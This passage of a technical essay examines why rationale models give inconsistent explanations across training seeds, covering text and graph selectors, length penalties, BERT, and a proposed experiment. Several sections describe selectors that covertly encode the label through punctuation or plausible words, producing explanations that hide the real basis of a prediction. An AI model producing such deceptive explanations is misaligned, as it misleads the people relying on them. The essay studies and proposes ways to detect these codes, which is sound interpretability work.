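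The weak point of this argument is the assumption that each run selects a phrase at random. Two phrases can tie in the objective while one is easier to learn, perhaps because it is more common in the training data. Every run might then select the easier phrase, and the rationales would be stable even though the objective doesn't require it. However, chance can matter even without an exact tie, because a small difference in loss provides only a weak training signal for selecting one phrase over the other.

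### Signalling the label with a comma

The selector reads the whole text, so it can predict the label itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of words, which is called label encoding. Suppose half the reviews are positive, and every review contains at least one comma and one full stop. The selector keeps only a full stop if it classifies the review as positive, and only a comma if it classifies it as negative. The predictor learns that a full stop means positive and a comma means negative. If the selector classifies every review correctly, the predictor's accuracy is 100%, even though both marks occur in every review and so neither is evidence of the label.

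The length penalty makes this worse. With the weights Lei and colleagues used on the beer data, the six-word colour phrase has a penalty of 0.0030, while a single comma in the middle of a review has a penalty of 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015. The code also gives the predictor the selector's best prediction from the entire review, and no excerpt used for its ordinary meaning can improve on that. In a two-class task, a perfect optimiser would therefore choose the code over the colour phrase.

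The model would still have many codes to choose from. The opposite code, with the comma for positive reviews, has the same accuracy, and two runs that learned opposite codes would share no selected words. If five tokens occur in every review (say the comma, the full stop, "the", "a" and "and"), there are 20 possible codes, and two runs with randomly chosen codes would select the same kind of token in one review out of five on average.

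Yu, Chang and colleagues observed such a code in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). According to Storek and colleagues, the selector received a label predicted by a classifier run on the full text, and learned to select a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones. This shows that the two networks can learn a code when the selector is given a label, but not how often they would do so with an ordinary selector, which has to predict the label itself.

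Punctuation codes might be rare because a code is useful only once both networks share it, while "ruby red-amber color" is informative to a predictor from the start. Lei and colleagues' best models selected mostly words from the right sentences, so such codes are not inevitable.

But once a code exists, the training objective may do little to remove it. After Ruggeri and Signorelli sabotaged FR to force a code on the first token, ordinary training left it with a nearly normal label F1 but very poor rationales.

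#### How to catch or disrupt a code

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that jointly trained selectors can encode predictions in their selections. It proposed evaluating selections with a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the input. Commas appear in both positive and negative reviews, so this predictor does no better than chance when given only a comma, which exposes a selector that uses commas as a code. Such a predictor is hard to train well for long texts. Liu and colleagues trained one on random words from beer reviews, and it was too poor to guide a selector, although a weak predictor could still distinguish a comma from a useful phrase.

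*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), from the group behind FR and MGR, describes the problem as a sampling bias. In the comma example, commas are equally common in both classes, but the selector picks them only from negative reviews, so the predictor sees them only with that label. The paper proposes searching for words that expose such a correlation and training the predictor not to rely on them. A comma picked from a positive review, for instance, would expose the correlation by making the predictor answer "negative".

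During training, Storek and colleagues disrupt codes with noise, randomly replacing some of the selected words before the predictor sees them. Words with a low TF-IDF score, which are common across documents and so carry little information about any one of them, are the most likely to be replaced. Suppose a selected comma has a 30% chance of replacement and "amber" a 5% chance, and the predictor has to guess whenever its word is replaced. The predictor is then right at most 85% of the time with the comma code but 97.5% of the time with a perfectly informative "amber", so the code is no longer the best solution.

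This noise improved rationale F1 by up to 21% in relative terms over the same kind of model without it. These results are averages over five seeds and measure agreement with annotators, so they don't show whether the runs selected more of the same words. In principle, the noise can help distinguish a real phrase from a comma, but not "utterly absurd" from "contrived", because both are fairly rare.

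### Words that merely correlate with the label

Reviewers who like how a beer looks often like how it smells too, so a selector trained on appearance ratings may keep praise for the smell. Storek and colleagues similarly note that a pleasant taste is a poor explanation of a good appearance rating, even though the two are strongly correlated.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed a causal criterion for such cases in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, which introduced MCD (minimum conditional dependence). Once the predictor has the words that caused the label, the remaining words should add no information about it. In symbols, the label $Y$ should be independent of $X_{-Z}$ given $X_Z$, where $X_Z$ is the selected words and $X_{-Z}$ is the rest. MCD measures any remaining dependence by comparing predictions from the full text and from the rationale, and trains the selector to make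 the two match.

In a simple example, half the reviews praise the colour and half criticise it. The look rating matches the colour comment 90% of the time. The smell comment matches the colour comment 80% of the time and has no other link to the rating. A predictor that reads only the smell comment is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. Adding the colour comment raises this to 90%, so selecting the smell comment violates the criterion. Selecting the colour comment satisfies it, because the smell comment adds nothing more.

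The ordinary objective also favours the colour comment here, since 90% is better than 74%. This isn't peculiar to the example. With ideal predictors,

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}\big(P(Y|X)\,\|\,P(Y|X_Z)\big) = H(Y|X_Z) - H(Y|X)$$

The left side is MCD's measure. On the right, $H(Y|X_Z)$ is the cross-entropy of the best possible predictor for the selected words, and $H(Y|X)$ depends only on the data. Changing the selection therefore changes MCD's measure and the ordinary loss by the same amount, so MCD can't break a tie between selections that the ordinary objective scores equally. It may well train better, though, because it gives the selector a graded prediction to match instead of just a label.

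The same group changed the criterion itself in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024). The new version rewards the selector for making the prediction from the unselected words differ as much as possible from the prediction from the full text. The table applies all three measures to the beer example, using KL divergence for the last two.

| Selected comment | Ordinary loss (lower is better) | MCD's measure (lower is better) | 2024 measure (higher is better) |
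|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Smell | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Something unrelated | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

The smell comment scores clearly better than an unrelated one under the first two measures, which can lead a selector to settle on it. The 2024 measure treats the two comments as equally useless.

The argument from correlated words is thus the weakest of the three for underspecification. Selecting these words usually gives a higher loss than selecting the words that matter, so a run that ends on them has found a worse solution, much as in interlocking. The losses tie only when the correlation is nearly perfect.

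### What graph networks show about seeds

The most direct evidence on seeds comes from networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, and explain their predictions. Like a rationale model, these networks have a selector and a predictor. The selector gives every edge of the graph (a chemical bond, for instance) a score between 0 and 1, and the predictor classifies the graph with its edges weighted by those scores.

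*Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) identifies redundancy as the root cause of these models giving inconsistent explanations when only the training seed changes. Redundancy here means edges that the explanation doesn't need, which remain because the constraint on the explanation's size is too weak. According to *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the constraint can end up too weak because graphs differ and because researchers choose its weight by validation accuracy.

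If the needed edges score high in every run while the unneeded ones vary, comparing runs should show which edges are unreliable. The 2025 paper's ensemble method is based on this finding and combines the explanations of several independently trained models.

#### Explaining an explanation

*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies inconsistency within a single trained model. The model's explanation is fed back into it to check whether it gives the same explanation again, and self-inconsistency is the total absolute difference between the two sets of edge scores. Because the model isn't retrained, a high value doesn't by itself mean that another seed would give a different explanation.

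The two kinds of inconsistency seem to be related. In data where the correct edges are known, the scores that change on the second pass mostly belong to unimportant edges, as we would expect from redundancy. To reduce the inconsistency, the paper fine-tunes the trained model so that its first and second explanations match. The paper's project page shows how five independently trained models explain the same graphs. Their explanations vary considerably before this fine-tuning and much less after it.

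A summary of the paper on the website Papernotes includes numbers. It lists a distance called SHD as the measure of consistency, and lower values mean closer agreement. SMGNN is a model that penalizes the size of the explanation. BA-2MOTIFS consists of artificial graphs with planted patterns, and the other two datasets consist of molecules.

| Model | BA-2MOTIFS | BENZENE | MUTAGENICITY |
|---|---|---|---|
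| SMGNN | 10.44 | 16.06 | 12.65 |
| With the ensemble | 4.99 | 8.55 | 6.21 |
| With self-consistency fine-tuning | 3.48 | 7.19 | 2.51 |
| With both | 1.52 | 4.14 | 1.44 |

The figures are second-hand and need some caution, although the same summary's scores for SMGNN's agreement with the correct edges match those Tai and colleagues report elsewhere. If the figures are correct, training a model to repeat its own explanations also makes separate runs more similar.

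Agreement between runs is not enough on its own, because runs that select everything always agree. The simplest model in these tests, GAT, has no size penalty. After self-consistency fine-tuning on MUTAGENICITY, its SHD was only 0.04, but Tai and colleagues report an average edge score of 99.99% for the same model, so it kept nearly the whole graph.

#### A proposed cause

In the May 2026 paper, Tai and colleagues look for the mechanism. A graph network computes each edge's score partly from the neighbouring edges, so the score changes when feeding the explanation back weakens some of those neighbours. They suggest that training gives some edges a stable signal, high or low, that doesn't depend on the neighbours, and leaves the rest dependent on them. They test this by comparing how much an edge's score changes on the second pass with how much its neighbours' scores change. The two changes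 correlated moderately for unimportant edges and less for important ones, except under a very strong size penalty. They call the hypothesis an explanatory framework and not a causal proof, which seems fair because they infer the signals from the behaviour the signals are meant to explain.

Their remedy needs no training. If an edge scores $m$ on the first pass and its score changes by $\Delta$ on the second, the corrected score is

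$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\Delta)\,m\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that drops from 0.8 to 0.3 gets a corrected score of 0.4, while an edge that stays at 0.8 keeps its score. The researchers measured agreement with the known correct edges by AUC, the probability that a correct edge outranks an incorrect one. With their main encoder, AUC rose in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 3.9 points.

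Applying this correction before the ensemble generally worked better than using the ensemble alone, which suggests that the second pass and the comparison between runs detect partly different unreliable edges. A model can therefore reproduce its own explanation perfectly even when another run produces a different one.

#### What carries over to text

The basic argument also applies to text selectors. Like graph selectors, they learn from labels alone and have a size penalty with an adjustable weight, and many selectors of both kinds train with the same Gumbel noise. If the length limit is loose, spare words can vary as freely as spare edges. Some text objectives even require padding. For example, Dai and Goebel's penalty on the squared gap from a target length pushes a selector to add words when it has selected fewer than the target, whether or not the text contains more evidence.

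Other parts carry over less well:

- **Size.** The explanations of the graph models are very large by the standards of text. GAT's average edge score on MUTAGENICITY was 89% before any remedy, whereas text models usually keep 10 to 20% of the words.
- **Soft scores.** At test time, the graph predictor receives every edge at reduced strength. Most text predictors receive a word fully or not at all.
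- **The correct answer.** The graph benchmarks come with known explanations, such as a planted pattern. If the evidence occurs only once, runs that find it can differ only in the padding they add. Film reviews repeat their evidence, so runs can also differ in which part of it they find.

The last difference matters most because it means "redundancy" refers to two opposite problems. In the graph studies, the limit is so loose that edges with no information are included, whereas in a film review it may be so tight that some good evidence is left out at random.

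### Would a tighter length limit make runs agree?

A small model shows how both problems depend on length. Take a text of 100 words in which four words are equally good evidence, each adding a little to accuracy, and 96 words are useless. A run selects a fixed number of words, starting with the useful ones, and fills any remaining places at random. The expected overlap between two runs is:

| Words selected | Expected overlap |
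|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.20 |

Tightening the limit from 20 words to four makes all the runs select the same words. Tightening it further makes their selections differ again and lowers accuracy, because each word lost was useful. The best limit equals the amount of evidence in the text, which varies from text to text, so a fixed share of words can't be right for all of them. A small penalty per selected word would work better than a fixed limit. It would remove the 96 useless words and keep the four useful ones, provided the penalty is smaller than what each useful word contributes.

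#### The effect of a size penalty on graphs

Tai and colleagues' results allow a rough test, because SMGNN's training loss is GAT's loss plus a size penalty. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds for three types of graph encoder where both accuracies are available.

| Data and encoder | AUC, no penalty | AUC, penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
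| MUTAGENICITY, GIN | 91.71 ± 6.00 | 98.12 ± 0.39 | 92.97 ± 0.78 | 89.53 ± 0.99 |
| MUTAGENICITY, GraphSAGE | 97.29 ± 1.50 | 98.39 ± 0.49 | 91.32 ± 1.31 | 89.73 ± 1.21 |
| MUTAGENICITY, GatedGCN | 97.87 ± 0.90 | 98.50 ± 0.30 | 90.57 ± 1.96 | 89.93 ± 1.04 |
| BENZENE, GraphSAGE | 92.10 ± 0.88 | 91.04 ± 2.17 | 92.31 ± 1.34 | 86.88 ± 8.80 |
| BENZENE, GatedGCN | 90.40 ± 2.31 | 88.88 ± 3.84 | 90.24 ± 3.07 | 82.66 ± 9.47 |

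On MUTAGENICITY, the penalty had the effect the redundancy account predicts. The spread in AUC fell with all three encoders, and it fell most with GIN, where the average edge score also fell from 89% to about 20%. The penalty lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.4 points.

On BENZENE, the same kind of penalty increased the spread in AUC with both encoders and lowered average accuracy by 5.4 and 7.6 points. Standard deviations of about 9 points suggest that some runs failed badly, so the penalty seems to have made training itself less reliable here. AUC, like rationale F1 and for the same reason, measures agreement between runs only indirectly.

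Very strong penalties do more damage. When Tai and colleagues raised SMGNN's penalty weight on BA-2MOTIFS, accuracy fell from 95–97% at low weights to about 93% at a weight of 0.5 and 81% at a weight of 1. At the highest weight, the scores of important edges depended on context even more than the scores of unimportant edges did. The experiment measured self-inconsistency rather than differences between seeds, but scores that depend so much on context seem unlikely to stay stable across runs.

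Too strong a penalty may also encourage something like label encoding. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) identifies graph explanations unrelated to how the model infers the label, and shows that many self-explaining networks can give such explanations and still achieve the lowest possible error. Tai and colleagues summarise the cause as overly strong pressure towards small explanations. The comma that incurs half the penalty of the colour phrase is the equivalent case in text.

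There is little evidence from text, but it also suggests that very tight limits are a bad choice. Rationale F1 varied far more across Ruggeri and Signorelli's FR runs on HateXplain at the tightest target than at the loosest, although part of that difference is probably arithmetic.

### Penalising informative leftovers

Another way to choose between equally predictive rationales is to penalise the selector for leaving out words that help predict the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* did this in 2019 by adding a third network, trained to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector must choose an informative rationale while leaving as little information about the label as possible in the remaining words.

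This works well against codes. If the selector keeps only a comma, all the real evidence is among the words it left out, and the third network can use that evidence to predict the label. The selector can lower the penalty only by selecting the evidence.

Whether the third network's penalty helps against repeated evidence depends on the length limit. If a review has three sufficient phrases and the limit allows one, two phrases always remain. The third network predicts equally well whichever phrase the selector keeps, so all three choices get the same penalty and stay tied. The 2024 leftover criterion has a worse version of this problem. Because the leftovers still reveal the label after any choice, the criterion scores a sufficient phrase no higher than a useless word, and training needs the ordinary prediction loss to tell them apart.

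If the limit allows all three phrases, the best selection contains all of them, and perfectly trained runs all choose it. In theory, this need not reduce accuracy, because the predictor receives more evidence. The rationale is longer, however, and in the more fully annotated film reviews, one that included all the evidence would take up roughly a third of the text.

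## Which cause accounts for the spread between runs

Noise can't be the only cause, because selectors without random masks also chose different words from one seed to the next. Published results don't fully separate the three explanations, and several causes may act together. Noise could push a run into a trap, for example, or settle a tie between two equally good phrases. But each explanation implies something different about how runs should behave:

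| Test | If noisy gradients are the cause | If interlocking is the cause | If the objective is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same initial weights and data order, different sampled masks | Runs end on different words | Runs usually end on the same words | Runs may end on different words, at equal loss |
| More masks per text | Runs agree more | Little change | Little change |
| Final loss of runs that chose different words | Often unequal | Higher in the trapped runs | Equal |
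| A deliberately bad start | Matters little | Largely decides the result | Matters if it leads to another selection that scores equally well |

The final loss is the most useful of these for distinguishing a failure of training from an objective that several solutions satisfy equally well. Papers rarely report it for individual runs, so accuracy is used as a rough substitute.

### Near-perfect accuracy with half the pattern missing

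The planted-string test of Ruggeri and Signorelli looks least like a failure of training. If a model keeps $n$ letters per string and $c$ of them belong to the three-letter pattern, its rationale F1 is $2c/(n+3)$. Solving for $c$ gives a rough count of the pattern letters that each model kept, averaged over strings and seeds:

| Model | Letters kept | From the pattern | Label F1 | Letters kept, lower target | From the pattern | Label F1 |
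|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR | 2.96 | 1.6 | 99.78 | 1.95 | 1.2 | 99.14 |
| MGR | 3.01 | 1.5 | 99.92 | 2.01 | 1.0 | 99.56 |
| MCD | 3.04 | 2.0 | 99.90 | 2.02 | 1.6 | 99.89 |
| G-RAT | 2.96 | 1.5 | 99.36 | 2.00 | 1.3 | 99.42 |
| GenSPP | 2.29 | 2.0 | 99.00 | – | – | – |

A trapped run should have a clearly higher prediction loss, and these near-perfect label scores leave little room for one.

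One possible reason is that two letters are enough. The patterns "aba", "baa" and "abc" end in "ba", "aa" and "bc", which are all different, so a selector that finds the pattern and always keeps its last two letters gives the predictor enough to identify it. GenSPP, the evolutionary search, may have learned something like this, since about 2.0 of the 2.29 letters it kept on average came from the pattern.

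That can't explain MGR's results at the lower target. MGR kept an average of one pattern letter per string, so in at least half of the strings it must have kept one or none. A single letter from a fixed place in the pattern identifies the class at most two times in three, because two of the three patterns always share that letter. The remaining information must have come from elsewhere, most likely from which letters the selector kept or the gaps between them. There are 190 ways to keep two letters out of 20, far more than the three needed to signal the class. This is an inference from average scores, and the decoys could also explain the results. They are fragments of the other classes' patterns, so the decoys in a string may provide information about its class.

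Either way, several selections lead to almost the same accuracy, as expected if the objective doesn't determine which one the model learns. But the objective also includes the penalties, which favour unbroken selections, so an MGR run with scattered letters could have a higher total loss than a run that kept the whole pattern, even with equal accuracy. Ruggeri and Signorelli don't report total loss, so the tie is clear only for the prediction part of the objective.

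GenSPP's rationale F1 varied by only 0.64 between seeds, but runs with the same F1 can select different letters, so this doesn't show that the best solution is unique. For example, a run that keeps the last two letters of each three-letter pattern and a run that keeps the outer two both have an F1 of 80, but they share only one letter per pattern. GenSPP also uses a different objective from the other models, so its stability may come from the objective as well as the search.

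### Runs that settled on the wrong words

Other failures do reduce accuracy. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu, Chang and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model on beer reviews with a penalty for selecting more than three pieces of text or more than 20% of the words. The selector tended to keep colour words such as "yellow", and they reported that accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.4%. Better words were available, so training seems to have reached a worse solution rather than one of several equally good ones.

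The clearest signs of occasional failure come from *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024), which reports results over five seeds for several methods on beer and hotel reviews. On the smell ratings, with about 10% of the text selected, the rationale F1 of RNP (Lei and colleagues' model) was 43.5 ± 21.7. Four runs at about 53 and one at about 5 would give this mean and spread. The same split fits the reported precision and recall, so a single failed run is more plausible than five evenly spread runs.

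The hotel service ratings are more informative about the kind of failure. With a target of 30% of the text, RNP's rationale F1 was 21.1 ± 11.9, which fits four runs at about 26 and one at zero. The share of text kept was 30.6% ± 0.7, so no run collapsed to an empty selection. Selecting 30% of the words at random would give an F1 of about 17, so a run at zero must have systematically avoided the marked words, for example by always choosing another part of the review.

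Storek and colleagues' noise injection, which replaces some of the selected words during training, didn't prevent this. In the same test, its F1 was 27.9 ± 15.6, which fits four runs at about 35 and one at zero.

If this reading of the averages is right, the selectors in the failed runs had settled on something specific and wrong, rather than staying random or picking a different good phrase. Either interlocking or a code would explain this. Accuracy for the individual runs would help to distinguish the two, since a run trapped by interlocking should predict worse and one with a successful code need not, but the paper's results tables list only rationale length and agreement with annotators.

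### What changes with BERT

Several papers report that more capable networks choose worse words under joint training. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) calls fine-tuning large models in this framework "still a significant challenge". It cites results from *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022), in which two methods built on BERT agreed with annotators much less than plain RNP with small recurrent networks did. The BERT models used one copy of the network as the selector and another as the predictor. Because they kept a preset share of the words, an empty or full selection at test time can't explain their low scores.

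Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly compare RNP with different networks on the smell ratings in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. Its rationale F1 was 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 with three layers and 32.0 with BERT. They took the BERT score from an earlier paper and trained the recurrent models themselves on the same shortened reviews, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gap.

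In a separate test with about 20% of the words selected, BERT was more accurate than the recurrent network (0.82 compared with 0.78). Yuan and colleagues counted a rationale as a failure if the prediction was right, the rationale contained at most 20% of the marked words, and at least 30% of it was punctuation or function words such as "with" and "a". By this definition, the BERT model failed on 47.7% of the test reviews. The 30% threshold is easy to meet, because ordinary sentences often exceed it. With a 50% threshold, the failure rate was 12.4%.

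Better accuracy with worse rationales again suggests that the prediction loss only weakly favours the right words. Another of their experiments suggests why this problem might be worse with BERT. They trained BERT and recurrent classifiers to predict the look ratings equally well, but the BERT classifier did better on smell and palate, which neither had been trained on. If a predictor can use comments about any aspect of the beer, training pushes the selector less strongly towards comments about the right one.

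The same paper also shows that selecting poor words can reduce accuracy, by an amount that varies between aspects. PLMR, the BERT method that Yuan and colleagues propose, raised rationale F1 for look from 25.2 to 56.8 and accuracy from 91.5% to 98.2%. For smell, it doubled F1 from 32.0 to 64.0, but accuracy rose only from 84.0% to 85.5%. Better words therefore clearly improve the objective for look, but for smell the improvement is small enough that chance could easily decide which words a run selects.

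#### Words that look alike to the selector

Yuan and colleagues propose a cause that none of the three explanations covers. They argue that in BERT's last layers, each word's vector has absorbed so much of its context that the vectors within a text become similar, so the selector has trouble telling useful words from useless ones. Their evidence is that the total variance of the vectors within a text drops sharply in the final layer. This isn't conclusive, because the variance also falls if all the vectors get shorter.

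PLMR provides a better test because it moves the selector. The earlier layers of BERT select the words and the later ones predict the label, and rationale F1 was highest when the selector used the first seven of the twelve layers. PLMR also removes some words before the final selection and uses the full text to guide the predictor during training. Without that guidance, F1 for smell was still 59.5, so most of the improvement came from changing the selector. Yuan and colleagues averaged the layer comparison over five seeds but don't report the spread, so the comparison shows that the selector's design affects average quality but doesn't show whether it makes runs agree.

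#### No consistent effect on the spread

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* reports that some methods become "highly sensitive to hyperparameters" with BERT. Its results across seeds are mixed. The table shows rationale F1 for RNP and the paper's own method, MRD, which selects words whose removal changes the prediction.

| Method and ratings | Small recurrent networks | BERT |
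|---|---|---|
| RNP, look | 60.0 ± 1.2 | 25.2 ± 1.7 |
| RNP, smell | 43.5 ± 21.7 | 32.0 ± 2.5 |
| MRD, look | 65.7 ± 1.1 | 54.6 ± 8.8 |
| MRD, smell | 68.1 ± 1.9 | 55.1 ± 4.5 |

All four averages were lower with BERT. MRD's spread grew on both sets of ratings, but RNP's fell sharply on smell. The BERT results for RNP come from another paper, so the network may not be the only cause of the change in its spread. Its low spread on smell is no reason to prefer BERT, since an F1 of 25.2 ± 1.7 means consistently poor agreement with annotators.

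Dai and Goebel found that BERT's accuracy varied little between seeds. On film reviews, BERT Base reached 0.912 ± 0.004 over ten seeds when it selected about 10% of the text, and 0.914 ± 0.004 when it read the full text. This is consistent with the other papers, because Dai and Goebel didn't measure agreement with annotators. Film reviews also repeat their evidence, so many different selections can give high accuracy.

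### Ten students of one teacher

Dai and Goebel's results with REKD, their distillation method, show that joint training sometimes fails to find a better solution that the same network can reach. Their smallest image network, ViT Tiny, was far more accurate on CIFAR-10 when trained with a teacher, while selecting the same share of the image.

They also report the joint objective's loss on development data, including the length penalty but excluding the terms for imitating the teacher. For ViT Tiny, this loss was 0.699 after ordinary training and 0.271 with the teacher. For ViT Small, a somewhat larger network, it was 0.344 and 0.145. If the models kept the same penalty weight, as the tuning procedure suggests, ordinary training ended at a much higher loss than the same network could reach. An open objective can't explain that gap, but noise or interlocking could.

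Copying the teacher's selections mattered far more than copying its predictions. ViT Small and ViT Tiny reached 0.967 and 0.930 when they imitated only the selections, but 0.702 and 0.65 when they imitated only the predictions, well below the 0.889 and 0.797 they reached without a teacher. Better prediction targets may have only helped the predictor fit a poor selection more closely, which would be a form of interlocking, but Dai and Goebel didn't test this.

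Training can fail without producing a wide spread between runs. On CIFAR-100, ViT Tiny scored 0.645 ± 0.005 when trained alone and 0.777 ± 0.007 with a teacher. All ten runs without a teacher seem to have missed the better solution by a similar amount, so comparing seeds would not have revealed the problem.

Accuracy varied less between runs with a teacher in five of six comparisons. However, all the students on a dataset learned from the same teacher, which was trained with a single seed, so their accuracy may have varied less only because they copied that teacher's choices.

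The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the spread if every student had a different teacher. It assumes that a student's accuracy changes by the same amount as its teacher's, and combines the two spreads as $\sqrt{s_{\text{student}}^2 + s_{\text{teacher}}^2}$. The ten teacher-type models on each dataset had spreads of 0.009 on CIFAR-10, 0.028 on CIFAR-100 and 0.004 on the film reviews.

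| Data | Student | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with one teacher | Estimated spread with different teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Small | 0.889 ± 0.019 | 0.968 ± 0.006 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Tiny | 0.797 ± 0.054 | 0.936 ± 0.003 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Small | 0.779 ± 0.028 | 0.845 ± 0.015 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Tiny | 0.645 ± 0.005 | 0.777 ± 0.007 | 0.029 |
| Film reviews | BERT Small | 0.881 ± 0.005 | 0.906 ± 0.002 | 0.004 |
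| Film reviews | BERT Mini | 0.863 ± 0.005 | 0.892 ± 0.002 | 0.004 |

On CIFAR-10, the students would still vary much less between runs than models trained without a teacher. On the film reviews, the benefit would nearly disappear, and on CIFAR-100 the students would vary more than models trained without a teacher. The true spreads could be smaller, since students may not inherit all of a teacher's weaknesses.

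These figures measure only accuracy. Dai and Goebel don't report how much the students' selections overlapped, and imitating one teacher should raise that overlap whether or not the teacher's choice was arbitrary. They had already trained ten teacher-type models on each dataset, so they could test this by pairing each student with a different one.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

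The most useful experiment would vary the sources of randomness one at a time in an otherwise fixed model. Ten runs would differ only in their initial weights, ten only in data order, ten only in sampled masks, and ten in all three. Dropout would stay the same throughout. The program would need a separate random number generator for each source, because with a shared generator, drawing an extra mask changes every later random choice.

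In other kinds of network, however, changing one source of randomness produces nearly as much spread as changing all of them, and even a tiny change to one initial weight can be enough. Runs with different masks might therefore diverge only because training amplifies any difference. A fifth group of ten runs, each with a tiny change to one initial weight, would provide a baseline. If the runs with different masks diverge no more than this group, mask sampling has no special role. Repeating the mask group with more masks per text would then test whether the amount of noise matters.

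With the small networks that Ruggeri and Signorelli used on HateXplain, the fifty runs would take about three hours on one consumer graphics card. The experiment should also use several starting points, because the runs from a single one might all fall into a trap or all avoid it.

Researchers should report the prediction loss and the penalties separately for each run, and the overlap in selected words for each pair of runs. The loss must come from texts outside the training set, because training loss can be as low for a worthless selection as for the right one. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector on the length and contiguity penalties alone, so that it kept 10% of each beer review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews but did much worse on new ones.

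Accuracy is also too coarse to determine whether two runs are tied. On HateXplain's roughly 1,300 test posts, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Comparing the two runs' losses post by post would detect smaller differences.

Two further checks would help to interpret the results:

- **A new predictor.** Freeze each selector and train a fresh predictor on its words. If a poor run's loss then matches that of the other runs, the old predictor was the problem. If the loss stays high, the selection itself is worse.
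- **The full text.** Give each trained predictor the whole text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, did this with five RNP models trained on the hotel service ratings with different settings. The predictors that did better on full text came from models with higher rationale F1. A predictor that does well on its own rationales but fails on the full text may have learned a code, although the unfamiliar length of the input could also confuse it.

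If runs whose rationales overlap little have equal losses, even after each selector is paired with a new predictor, the objective does not determine which rationale is selected. If these runs also do well on full text, repeated evidence is a more likely cause than a code between selector and predictor. If the runs fall into groups with clearly different losses, and the initial weights largely determine which group a run joins, interlocking is the better explanation. Noise would be the main cause if runs with different masks diverge more than the baseline group and converge as the number of masks grows.

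## Whether one trained model's rationale can be trusted

Most people who read a rationale see the output of a single training run. The developer deploys one model, and its users never learn what a model trained with another seed would have selected. There are two common views of how much to trust such a rationale.

On one view, the rationale is faithful to the model that produced it, and other runs are irrelevant. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) describes a similar case in credit scoring, where an applicant has a distribution of possible scores until the lender picks a model, which fixes the score. By the same reasoning, a second run of a rationale model is a different model. It may reach the same label from different words, and both rationales can be correct.

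The opposing view starts from the fact that nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) calls two models approximately equivalent if we can't justify using one instead of the other. If the explanation changes between such models, it depends partly on chance. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an automated legal judgment for which equally good models produce many different explanations. Showing the litigant just one of them would be at least partly arbitrary, even if that explanation sounded plausible.

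Both views can be right, because the first is about what one model did and the second is about what people want an explanation for. But the argument for faithfulness also has a gap unrelated to seeds.

### The argument from faithfulness by construction

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The predictor receives only the selected words.
2. So the dropped words can't affect the prediction.
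3. So the rationale contains everything the prediction was based on.
4. Another seed gives another model, whose different rationale can be just as faithful to that model.

The design guarantees step 1, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, note that researchers usually call a rationale faithful on that basis alone. Step 2 doesn't follow from it, because the selector has read the whole text. Write $s$ for the selector, $f$ for the predictor and $\odot$ for applying the mask to the text. The prediction is

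$$\hat{y} = f\big(s(x) \odot x\big)$$

Changing a dropped word can't change the prediction if we keep the old mask, but it may if we let the selector run again, because the mask may change. Someone who asks whether a word mattered usually wants to know about the second case, which step 1 doesn't cover.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it gives the predictor "disappointed", which looks like a more acceptable reason, and the predictor predicts "negative". If the review had been about Hawaii, the model would have predicted "positive", even though "Iran" was never in the rationale.

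The predictor can learn to infer the label from which words the selector passes on. Suppose "disappointed" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, since people also write "not disappointed". The word alone then doesn't predict the label. But if the selector passes it on only after judging a review negative, and that judgement is right 90% of the time, then 90% of the reviews in which the predictor sees "disappointed" will be negative, and it will learn to associate the word with that label. Unlike a comma that encodes the label, "disappointed" looks like a plausible rationale, so a reader has no reason to suspect a problem.

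Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, construct an extreme case. They start with an ordinary black-box classifier that reads the full text. Their selector keeps the first word if this classifier predicts "positive" and the first two words if it predicts "negative", and a second classifier learns to recover the prediction from the words kept. The resulting model is as accurate as the original classifier and no easier to understand. In a less obvious version, the selector keeps the three most positive words or the three most negative, depending on the first classifier's prediction. An ordinary selector could learn to imitate either rule.

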